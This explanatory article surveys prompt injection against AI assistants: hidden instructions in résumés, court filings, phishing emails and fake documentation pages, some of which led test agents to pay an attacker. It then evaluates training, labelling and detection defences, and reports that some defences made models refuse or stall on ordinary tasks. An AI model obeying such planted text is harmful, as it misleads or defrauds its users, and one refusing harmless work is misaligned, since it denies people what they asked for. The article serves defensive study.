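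According to the log, ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI never fetched the page. ChatGPT said so, while Copilot recommended a real product with a similar name and Meta AI invented a buying guide. These three can't count as having resisted the injection, so it succeeded against one in nine assistants rather than one in twelve. The assistants' own accounts would not have been a reliable way to tell which of them had fetched the page.

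A test with one page can show that an assistant is capable of obeying such text, but it is very weak evidence of how often the assistant does so, and it can't support a ranking. Eleven of the assistants had a single run, and an assistant that obeys a fifth of the time would pass a single run 80% of the time. Mistral's failure might have been typical or unlucky. The test used one deliberately obvious instruction and one question over two days in June, and the companies may have changed their products since.

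The page also claimed, without evidence, that the battery failed after about three months. Of the eight assistants that answered from the page, four repeated this as fact and four said it was unverified. Search Engine World suggests that this matters more to brands than the injection does. The result shows that someone can mislead an assistant's users by publishing a false review, without hiding anything or addressing the AI.

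### Sellers and job applicants

Search marketers have a motive to plant text, since a favourable summary can send them customers. Google found promotional injections that an automated marketing tool seemed to have written. Khodayari and colleagues counted 1,040 injections that promoted content or products. Another 542 were instructions to cite a particular source, but these came from only two hosts, so a single site can make a practice look widespread. Some businesses target the assistant's memory instead, as 31 companies did with their "Summarize with AI" buttons.

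Job applicants are the best-measured group. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ. They used a program to find text that was tiny, close to the background colour or otherwise invisible, then a language model to judge whether each passage was an attempt to manipulate the screening. This method flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

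More than 90% of these contained hidden keywords, such as a list of programming skills, and no instruction. Zhang and colleagues call this "data injection". Applicants were already doing it in 2019 to get past ordinary keyword searches, before employers commonly used language models for screening. Based on the paper's percentages, about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions. An employer looking only for instructions to an AI would therefore find few of the manipulated résumés. Two general-purpose injection detectors, tested on 100 confirmed cases, found only five and seven.

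According to the study's summary, hidden injections have increased noticeably over the past one to two years. The study's figures are more mixed. In the dataset that goes back furthest, the share with hidden injections was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the other dataset, the share fell, but the total number of résumés grew faster, so the estimated number of manipulated résumés still rose.

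The 1% figure could be too high or too low, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a conservative lower bound. They estimated from a manual check that about 86% of the flagged résumés were genuine cases, which would bring the share down to 0.9%. To look for missed cases, they checked 100 résumés that two different detectors had not flagged, and found none. With a sample that small, up to about 3% of unflagged résumés could still be missed cases, three times the share they reported.

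The study did not test whether any of the hidden text worked, because the résumés came without hiring decisions. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which planted self-praise raised an applicant's ranking when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it. The advantage collapsed once the practice became widespread.

### Courts and academic journals

In July 2026 a plaintiff without a lawyer filed two documents in a Connecticut court containing tiny white text that instructed any AI reading them to agree with the plaintiff. *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court*, from the law firm Harris Beach Murtha, recounts that Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reviewing the case on paper. The article's author knows of no earlier case that a US court has caught.

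Spader noted that the court doesn't use AI to process documents (Koebler, 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*), so no court model read the hidden text. It might have affected the other side's AI summary if their lawyers used AI to summarise the filing. The plaintiff described the hidden text as an audit of the court's systems but, after a warning, hid more text in later filings, including a link to a cartoon video. On 6 August, Spader withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically.

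The risk is greater in a court that does use AI. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) cites a warning made a year earlier by Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel that hidden text could bias an AI summary of a brief without a judge ever seeing the text. In a Brazilian case, lawyers hid instructions telling a court's model to apply only superficial legal scrutiny. The model flagged the text instead of complying, and the lawyers were fined $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

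In September, two justices of Brazil's Supreme Court voted to fine a lawyer in that court's first prompt injection case (Macia, 2026, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*). The lawyer admitted the tactic and blamed it on anguish, while one of the justices, Cristiano Zanin, denied using AI for his votes. In November, another of the country's highest courts, the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, found hidden commands in at least 40 filings (Bonin, 2026, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*). That many filings in one court suggest that the Connecticut plaintiff's idea is not especially unusual, though we can't tell from them how often it has influenced a case.

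In 2025 some academics also tried to manipulate peer review by planting instructions to AI reviewers in preprints, which are papers posted before formal review. Zhang and colleagues mention this as one of the isolated cases reported before their own measurement. Like the applicants and litigants, these academics had a personal stake in one decision and could write the document that the decision-maker would read.

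### Criminals and the companies that report on them

Criminals also plant text to steal money through agents that can make payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In one, a fake software documentation page told AI coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, payable to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, a site impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, told agents to rank it first. In both campaigns, the attackers manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find the page.

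Zscaler then ran its own agent on the pages with 26 models. Four made the fraudulent payment. Two others rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. The pages are evidence that criminals have started to try this attack, and the test shows that it can work on some models. The payments took place in Zscaler's sandbox, so they aren't evidence that anyone lost money.

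Barracuda's phishing sample from October 2026 is even weaker evidence. The email was meant to get the recipient to open a password-protected attachment, and its hidden text could make an assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Mascellino noted that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden instructions for the AI to add a fake request to change a supplier's payment details. This is similar enough to Gibney's laboratory test to make the threat believable, but one real email can't show how many others there are or how many assistants followed their hidden instructions.

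Zscaler and Barracuda sell protection against attacks, so they benefit when customers are worried. Their examples may be genuine, but a company can choose which examples to publish and leave out how many emails or pages it searched to find them. Headlines can add to the alarm. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered reports by Google and Forcepoint, described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents. The count by Khodayari and colleagues gives a better sense of scale. They found prompt injections on one page in 124,000, and much of the injected text consisted of nonsensical requests.

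Sources other than the security companies also have commercial interests. HireEZ supplied the résumés for Zhang and colleagues' study, employs one of its authors and uses both of the study's detectors in its product. Google makes assistants that read the web, so it has reasons to be reassuring as well as alarming. In its report, Google describes the attacks it found as unsophisticated and predicts that they will soon grow in scale and complexity.

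## Can a model be trained to ignore injected instructions?

Instruction tuning rewards a model for following requests wherever they appear. One remedy is to train it on examples where the correct response ignores a planted request, which makes injections much less likely to succeed. The choice of examples matters because this training can also teach the model to ignore its user.

### Ranking instructions by source

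*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) described how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source. The developer's system message came first, then the user's message, then text from tools, such as web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is "aligned" with the ones above it. If the instruction is "misaligned", the model should ignore it, or refuse if it could not continue otherwise. For example, when a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars, a customer's request to speak Spanish is aligned, but a request to sell a car for a dollar is misaligned.

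For aligned instructions, the researchers started with a request such as writing a 20-line poem in Spanish, had a language model split it into parts, and spread the parts over different levels of the ranking. The training target was the answer to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, the target was the answer the model would have given if it had never seen them.

Wallace and colleagues treated summaries and translations more strictly. They argued that a text to be summarised can't contain an aligned instruction, because the model should summarise the text whatever it contains. To build examples, they had a model write injections for such tasks, then collected answers from a model with an extra system message telling it to treat any instructions in the text as data. They used GPT-4 to discard the cases where the injection had worked. They then trained a model on the remaining answers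 with the extra message removed, so that it would learn to treat such instructions as data without being told. After this training, a model asked to translate a text containing a command translated the command with the rest.

The trained model beat a comparison model on every main test of resistance, by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. Merely describing the ranking in the system message helped far less. General ability did not suffer, but the model refused more harmless requests on two tests designed to provoke that mistake, one made up of innocent questions about the system prompt and the other of ordinary requests worded like jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, and even in 2024 Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working.

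OpenAI later split the top level in two, which made the order system, developer, user, tool. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines this ranking exactly. The definition starts with all possible answers and goes through the levels from the top down. Each level removes the answers that don't satisfy its instructions, unless that would leave no answers, in which case the level is skipped.

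This definition resolves conflicts between instructions, but it doesn't by itself protect a summary. Suppose a mail app's developer asks for a summary of under 50 words, and the hidden sentence in the rowing club's email asks for the fee to be given as £90. A summary can follow both instructions, so the definition, read literally, allows the hidden one. To prevent this, either the developer's instruction has to require accuracy, or the model has to treat the email as containing no instructions for it, as Wallace and colleagues proposed.

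### Training on easy tasks with hard conflicts

Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They kept the tasks simple, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, so that a failure would show the model had obeyed the wrong instruction, not that the task was too difficult. A short Python program scored each answer, because the model could learn to fool an AI judge. During training, a second model wrote the conflicting lower-priority messages and tested them on the latest version of the first model, so the attacks got harder as that model improved.

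This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of resistance from 84.1% to 94.1%. The score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own set of injections against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on a public test, CyberSecEval 2. OpenAI's set was fixed in advance, so a perfect score means the model resisted those particular attacks.

The model's scores on science and mathematics tests stayed about the same, but its ordinary chat got slightly worse. Its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

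Part of the training taught the model when not to refuse. In one exercise, the system prompt contained a password but stated that it wasn't confidential. When Guo and colleagues left these exercises out, average resistance to attacks rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on a set of safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

Other researchers have since extended the approach. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a five-level hierarchy and accounts for the severity of each violation during training. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two conflicting instructions for processing text and runs a Python program for each to produce the right and wrong answers. These text-processing tasks are closer to what a rewriting tool does, but the conflicts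 are between a developer and a user, not between a user and the author of an email.

### Separating the prompt from the data

A summary feature needs only two levels, one for the developer's prompt and one for the data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with these two levels. The first part of the system is ordinary code that puts the prompt and the data into a fixed format, separated by reserved tokens, and deletes anything in the data that could disrupt the format. This addresses the weakness Evan Zhou found in Apple's Rewrite tool, where a user could type imitations of the role markers.

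The second part is the training. The researchers instruction-tuned models that had only learned to continue text, and in some of the examples they added an extra instruction to the data. The target answer responded to the prompt and ignored the added instruction. In tests on Llama and Mistral models, handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time, with little or no loss in the quality of ordinary answers. An attack that used the model's internal calculations to search for an effective string was much harder to stop. Its success rate on Llama fell from 97% to 58%.

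A second paper, *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), attributed this to StruQ's training objective, which made the right answer more likely but did not directly make the attacker's answer less likely. A language model can write so many different answers that raising the probability of one has little effect on most of the others, including the attacker's. By contrast, in a program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, raising the probability of "cat" necessarily lowers that of "dog".

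### SecAlign's training objective

SecAlign therefore shows the model both answers. One of its training examples consists of:

- **The input:** The prompt asks for a Python function that performs the task in the data. The data says to determine whether a number is prime, then asks whether dinosaurs exist.
- **The preferred answer:** A Python function that tests for prime numbers.
- **The rejected answer:** A statement that dinosaurs are extinct.

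The dinosaur question comes from another example in the same public dataset, which gives the statement about extinction as the correct answer. The researchers can therefore build all their training examples by combining existing ones, without paying anyone to write attacks or judge answers. In 90% of the examples, the planted question just follows the real data. In the rest, the planted text also imitates the end of one exchange and the start of another.

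Training then adjusts the model to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

L = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where r(y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

- **x** is the input, including the planted question.
- **y⁺** is the preferred answer and **y⁻** is the rejected one.
- **π(y | x)** is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to input x.
- **π₀(y | x)** is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
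- **r(y)** measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since then.
- **β** sets how strongly a change in probability counts, and here it is 0.1.
- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both values of r are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training then makes the prime-number function twice as likely and the dinosaur answer a thousand times less likely, the first value of r becomes 0.07, the second becomes −0.69, and the loss falls to about 0.38. Comparing the model with its frozen copy also discourages large changes in how the model writes.

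The researchers checked whether the second answer made a difference by measuring the average log probability of the rejected answers in a Llama 7B model. StruQ lowered it to about −140, and SecAlign to about −300, without making the preferred answers less likely. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the strongest attack they tried succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign, although neither method was trained on attacks of that kind.

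SecAlign reportedly had little effect on the models' usefulness. The quality of general answers stayed the same for the two instruction-tuned models tested, and scores on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, fell by two to three points for two others. But Chen and colleagues warned that every task in their usefulness tests had a single instruction, so they didn't know how the models would handle several legitimate ones.

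### A shortcut that broke agents

That warning was well founded. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger Meta model, and tested it on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks that a model completes by calling tools. When nobody was attacking it, the model completed 59.8% of the tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2% after.

SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes after several instructions in the system message. In one task, a user asked the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and the model returned an empty answer.

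The researchers moved about half of the planted instructions to the start of the data, so that the model couldn't learn to spot them by position. They also had the original 70B model write the preferred and rejected answers itself, because the answers in SecAlign's dataset came from a much older model and training on them pulled the new model towards a weaker style. AgentDojo completion was 15.5% with either change alone and 84.5% with both.

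| Measure | Original Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 92.8% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Requests planted in text that the model carried out | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% | 52.6% | 74.6% |

SecAlign's perfect score against attacks in the second row means very little, because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to hijack. Meta-SecAlign did improve on the original model, and it stopped making certain mistakes with its tools, such as calling them in loops. Chen and colleagues don't know why, and they saw no such gain in the other models they trained.

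The largest loss on their eight tests of usefulness was 2.7 percentage points, which is a single task in a set of 37 web tasks. The trained models are free to download, but they don't solve the problem. An attack tailored to the 70B version still succeeded 47.1% of the time on a different test.

### Giving data a different internal form

In all of these methods, the model can identify a passage as data only from the markers around it. A developer can instead change the numbers that represent each token. Wu and colleagues proposed one way to do this in 2024, called instructional segment embeddings. The model learns one extra list of numbers for each role and adds it to the embedding of every token in that role. The word "send" then has a different embedding in an email than in the developer's prompt, however far it is from the nearest marker.

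ASIDE follows the same idea. Its model obeyed planted requests more often when they had the embeddings meant for instructions, which is still the best evidence that the embeddings matter.

There is less evidence on how segment embeddings compare with better training examples. Chen and colleagues left them out of their comparison with SecAlign because no official code was available. The two approaches can be combined, since a model still has to learn from examples what the extra numbers mean. But adding embeddings requires changing the model's internals, so an app maker who rents a model from OpenAI or Google has to wait for those companies to do it.

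### Attackers in the training loop

Companies that sell access to their models have gone further with training against live attackers. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google continuously runs automated attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini, adjusting them to each defence. In the main scenario, a user asks for a summary of some emails, one of which tries to make Gemini send private information to the attacker. Google used the results to fine-tune Gemini 2.5.

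Earlier research found that this kind of training often makes a model worse at ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues say a company can avoid any noticeable loss with a concerted effort. They also call the training "clearly not sufficient" on its own, because nobody can list every possible attack, but say it makes attacks harder and more expensive.

OpenAI has automated the attacker more fully. In December 2025, its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described using reinforcement learning to find ways to hijack its browser agent before criminals did. The following March, Guo and colleagues, who had trained a model against a fixed attacker, asked what would happen if both learned at the same time. *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, describes a system that does this. Its attacker, also called GPT-Red, sends an attack, observes the response and tries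 again, while a varied group of defending models trains against it. OpenAI then used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it used as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest training runs of this kind.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier, on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection. This figure doesn't show how much safer summaries of other people's emails became, because those are exposed to indirect injection. It also doesn't give the absolute failure rates, which could have fallen from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%. In the comparison that Bruce Schneier reported, the two models performed almost equally. Both findings can be true because the tests used different attacks. Together, they suggest that a large gain on the kind of attack a company trains against may not carry over to other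 kinds.

Chen and colleagues also list Anthropic's work on Opus 5 among recent efforts to resist stronger attacks. Opus 5's results in browser tests are among the best published. But these results come from a finished model that differs from its predecessors in many ways, so they can't show how much of its resistance came from training against injections.

### The same attack by another route

An attack can also reach the model by a route that its training didn't cover. *TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) tested this with school mathematics problems on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. After solving a problem, the model received a message meant to change its answer, for example by presenting a wrong answer as verified, and had to answer again. An attack counted as successful only if the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

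The researchers presented the same hostile text as a follow-up chat message, a retrieved document, the output of a tool or a message from another AI agent. Attacks in follow-up messages succeeded 18% of the time against six versions of the model that had been trained only against attacks in that form. When the same text arrived as a retrieved document, the attacks succeeded 53% of the time. The models may have treated the documents as more authoritative, but the formatting and position of the text also differed, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

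TRACER trains a model to protect its reasoning as well as its final answer. The reward is higher if the model reaches the right answer and keeps the sound parts of its earlier reasoning. To stop the model from ignoring everything it reads, the reward also favours changing a wrong answer when the new information is valid. A further term in the loss keeps the reasoning after an attack close to the reasoning before it. When only correct final answers were rewarded, attacks in retrieved documents succeeded 21.3% of the time. The fuller reward reduced this to 13.8%, and adding the loss term reduced it to 6.1%.

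| Training | Follow-up message | Retrieved document | Tool output | Message from another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 65.5% | 59.4% | 46.5% |
| Documents only | 14.5% | 6.1% | 25.7% | 26.5% |
| Tool output only | 20.0% | 20.2% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Documents and tool output | 11.3% | 5.2% | 21.7% | 17.5% |

Training on documents alone gave strong protection there but much less elsewhere. Adding tool output to the training produced the lowest average, 13.9%, but didn't make the model equally safe on every route. The model still solved 78% to 82% of the problems when nobody attacked it. The 6.1% figure comes from 10 successes in 164 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 11%.

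This means an app developer can't reliably judge how well a model will resist text in a document by testing the same text in a chat window. Mishra and colleagues found a similar gap in resistance in four other models that hadn't had TRACER's training, including a larger Qwen model.

### What carries over to summaries and rewrites

Summarising should be one of the easier cases for this kind of training, since the model never needs to follow instructions in the text it summarises. It is therefore surprising that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which almost never carried out an attacker's action on AgentDojo, carried out 52.6% and 74.6% of the requests planted in ordinary text tasks. These requests were harmless side questions from the test set used for the separation score, and each had six chances to succeed. Newer versions of both models have since been released. The gap may reflect what companies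 train for, because an assistant that forwards someone's mail is a more obvious danger than one that answers a stray question. A false fee in a summary could be among the less obvious dangers, since producing it requires no suspicious action.

Meta-SecAlign did much better on the same requests, at 4.0%. Chen and colleagues also planted between two and ten versions of one instruction in the middle of each of 11,000 news articles. The original model followed the instruction 52.9% of the time and the trained one never did. The task was to suggest questions for a journalist to ask, which, like summarising, requires the model to read the whole article. But the planted instructions were all meant to make the model print a fixed phrase, so the test provides little evidence about subtler changes to the content.

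Rewriting is harder because the model has to keep the instruction in the text without acting on it. If a note says to book a room for Friday, the rewritten note should still say so. SecAlign improved rewriting even though the preferred answers in its training examples leave out the planted instruction, which might be expected to teach the model to delete such sentences. In a sample of 50 instruction-like sentences, the original Llama 3 8B Instruct treated 16% as text to rewrite, and the trained version 52%. With the 70B model and Meta-SecAlign's improved method, the share of correct rewrites rose from 19.8% to 78.9% on 804 sentences, which would still leave a rewriting tool mishandling about one in five.

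Like ASIDE, these defences depend on the app identifying which text is data. If someone pastes an email into a chatbot along with a question, the model receives all of it as the user's message, so the ranking gives any sentence an attacker put in the email the user's authority.

If a model ignores an injection, the user may not learn that someone attempted one. The answers that SecAlign trains models to prefer never mention the planted text. OpenAI says it wants its models to either ignore injections or flag them to users. Flagging is more useful when the model is summarizing an email, because a user who isn't warned may trust the rest of a hostile message.

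None of these methods teaches a model to recognise a false statement. In TRACER's main test, the model has already solved the problem and can keep its own answer, but a summariser can get the membership fee only from the email. A model that learned all of this training perfectly could still repeat the wrong figure from a forged thread like Forcepoint's.

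## Can labels, filters and detectors catch injected instructions?

An app maker who rents a model can't retrain it, but can change or check the text before the model reads it. A company that runs its own copy of a model can also monitor or adjust the model's calculations while the model reads. These defences don't require retraining, so developers can add them to existing products.

### Cleaning the text

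An app can start by removing text that a person can't see. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injections on social websites, recommends both sanitising and normalising text. Sanitising removes hidden passages and text positioned off the screen, but according to the paper it may also discard some material the user needs. Normalising deals with zero-width characters, which take up no space, and letters that look like other letters.

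*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for personal AI assistants, cleans untrusted text in five steps:

1. Replace control characters with a visible symbol.
2. Delete characters that change the direction of the text.
3. Delete zero-width characters.
4. Mark any line that starts with an imitation role label as user content.
5. Alter any line that could close the quoted block around the untrusted text.

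The last two steps address attacks like Evan Zhou's on Apple's Rewrite tool, which disguised part of a passage as the developer's text. The framework's documentation calls prompt injection an open research problem and doesn't guarantee a complete defence against it.

A cleaner that recognised white text on a white background would remove the false fee from the rowing club's notice every time, because it is ordinary code and the wording of the text can't change what it does. But it would not remove visible instructions. The invitations that hijacked Gemini had their instructions in the event title, and Forcepoint's forged email thread worked without any hidden text. An app can't delete every title and quoted reply without making the feature useless.

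### Labels and reminders

The developer can also tell the model which text is data. The simplest way is to remind the model in the system prompt not to follow instructions in the document. Another way, called a sandwich, is to repeat the user's task after the document, so that the last instruction the model reads is the user's.

Microsoft researchers developed a more elaborate method called spotlighting. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three forms:

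- **Delimiting** puts a special symbol before and after the document and tells the model not to obey anything in between.
- **Datamarking** replaces every space in the document with a symbol, so the rowing club's notice would read "The^annual^fee^is^£40". The symbol then identifies the text as data all the way through, including in the middle of a long document.
- **Encoding** converts the whole document into a standard computer code, which a capable model can read without a separate decoding step.

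The tests used 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a version of the same simple attack, an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents with no defence, the attack succeeded 50% to 60% of the time. A reminder made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero.

Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four ordinary language tests. Encoding lowered them sharply because the model made decoding errors, although GPT-4 handled encoding well. Hines and colleagues advised against relying on delimiters, since an attacker who discovered the symbol could type it into the document.

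Google later tried a version of spotlighting on Gemini that inserted a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. Shi and colleagues found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attacker's trigger phrases, and that it mostly preserved the quality of summaries. Hines and colleagues attributed the effect of Microsoft's version to the marks continuously signaling where the text came from. Each explanation may be right for its own version, because Google's splits words and Microsoft's changes only the spaces.

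Newer tests have been less encouraging. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) planted five kinds of attack in passages that Llama 3.1 70B had to use to answer 694 questions. On average, the attacks succeeded 70.5% of the time with no defence, 56.6% with spotlighting and 29.4% with a sandwich defence. One kind of attack changed the topic naturally before giving its instruction, and spotlighting lowered its success rate only from 97.8% to 96.8%.

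Reminders also became less effective as documents got longer. With one reminder, attacks succeeded 43.1% of the time in short passages and 81.4% in passages of about 4,000 words. Phan and colleagues used delimiter-based spotlighting, so their results don't show how well datamarking or encoding would protect a current model.

### Scanners that look for attacks

A detector is usually a small classifier that gives each piece of text a score, and the application blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Apple's guardrails similarly screen the input and output of its on-device model.

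Microsoft announced its detector, Prompt Shields, in March 2024, with separate protection against direct and indirect attacks (Zarfati, 2024), and has since added spotlighting to it. Detection is one layer of Microsoft's wider defences, alongside user consent and fixed rules that block known ways of stealing data (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft says Prompt Shields raises fewer false alarms because it considers the context of a prompt, but the company's announcement gives no false-alarm rate.

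Meta and others publish detectors that researchers can download. Liu (2026) compared fifteen of them in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. To collect harmless text, Liu ran the correct tool calls for the tasks in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no model or attacker involved. Liu then planted published attacks in the same data and ran the calls again. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and programming answers.

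The second column below shows how much harmless AgentDojo text each detector flagged at its normal setting. For the other columns, Liu adjusted each detector to flag 1% of the harmless text in that benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless text flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
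| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard looks like the best choice on BIPIA alone, but it misses almost every attack in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though not the attacks in Liu's main test. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. When the 62 attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had trained on and 55.8% of the ones it hadn't. Liu concludes that a detector works on text that resembles its training examples in form, and that having seen an attack's wording doesn't help much.

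A scanner can also miss an instruction because it doesn't read all the text. Many detectors take in only 512 tokens (a few hundred words), and some ignore the rest of a longer document. The model behind a "Summarise" button reads the whole email, so an instruction near the end can reach the model without being scanned.

Most scanners aren't given the user's request, either. Liu gave two general-purpose language models the request along with the text, and asked whether the text was meant to make the assistant do something else. The models caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the agent benchmarks, again with 1% false alarms. But on BIPIA, one of them caught only 1% of the attacks that changed how the assistant carried out the user's own task. The false fee in the rowing club's summary would be an attack of this kind. Liu's question was mainly about actions, so a different question might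 work better.

### A million emails

Another difficulty for detectors is that harmless emails greatly outnumber attacks. In an invented example, a mail service scans 1,000,000 emails, of which 100 contain injections. Its detector catches 95% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the clean emails.

- **True alarms:** 95% of 100 is 95.
- **False alarms:** 1% of 999,900 is 9,999.
- **Share of alarms that are real:** 95 out of 10,094, or 0.94%.

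The service gets about 105 false alarms for every real one, and the detector misses five injections. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 clean emails.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) calculated the same effect for two detectors they had trained. When one input in ten was an attack, 89.3% of the first detector's alarms and 81.3% of the second's were real. When one input in 1,000 was an attack, these shares fell to 7.0% and 3.8%. Both detectors had scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a standard measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. Attacks were far more common in the test set that produced those scores than in ordinary traffic.

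Overall accuracy is even less informative. In the invented example, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99% of the emails. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes a similar problem with data from a contest to attack an email assistant. Fewer than 1% of the entries fully succeeded, so a program that always predicted failure would have been more than 99% accurate.

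The real share of emails that contain injections is unknown. On the public web, Khodayari and colleagues found injections on at least one page in 124,000. At that rate, the hypothetical detector would raise about 1,300 false alarms for each injection it caught.

A large company could pay security staff to investigate alarms. The provider of a free summary feature would find this harder, because staff would have to read users' private mail and the feature brings in no money to pay them. If the provider refused to summarise flagged emails, it would stop 95 attacks but leave 9,999 harmless emails without a summary. If it showed a warning instead, more than 99% of the warnings would be wrong, and users would soon learn to ignore them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists interrupted work and lost trust among the harms of false alarms.

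A provider can limit the harm from false alarms by responding with something milder than a block, such as leaving links out of the summary. This also gives users less protection when an injection is real, since the summary could still contain a false amount.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

The invented example assumes that every clean email has the same 1% chance of a false alarm. In practice, false alarms are more common for text that contains instructions or discusses them.

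Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts from public datasets, all about subjects such as security, system prompts and the behaviour of AI models. The better of their two detectors wrongly flagged 31.4% of them. It flagged 59.1% of the prompts that contained certain kinds of instruction, such as asking a model to play a role, and 24.7% of the others. A simpler detector gave an injection probability of 85% to a request for help writing a system prompt that would resist hijacking.

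The researchers tried to correct this by adding 419 harmless examples to the training data. The false alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar handwritten prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. A developer who tested only on handwritten prompts would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

A single word can cause a false alarm. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that inserting one word common in attacks into harmless text raised refusals by 40% to 50%, both in filters and in models trained to resist injection. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a model trained with StruQ that refused documentation about ignoring spaces when comparing files and about overriding a default time limit, because of the words "ignore" and "override".

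Texts that people have good reasons to want summarised can contain language that resembles injected instructions. A recipe, which these studies didn't test, consists largely of commands and may well tell the cook to ignore the instructions on a packet. A manual explains how to override settings, and an article about prompt injection is likely to quote some attacks. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a set of combined defences interfered with 5.7% of legitimate retrieved texts, and most of the affected texts contained language that resembled instructions. Someone who mostly reads technical manuals would therefore see more interference than this average suggests.

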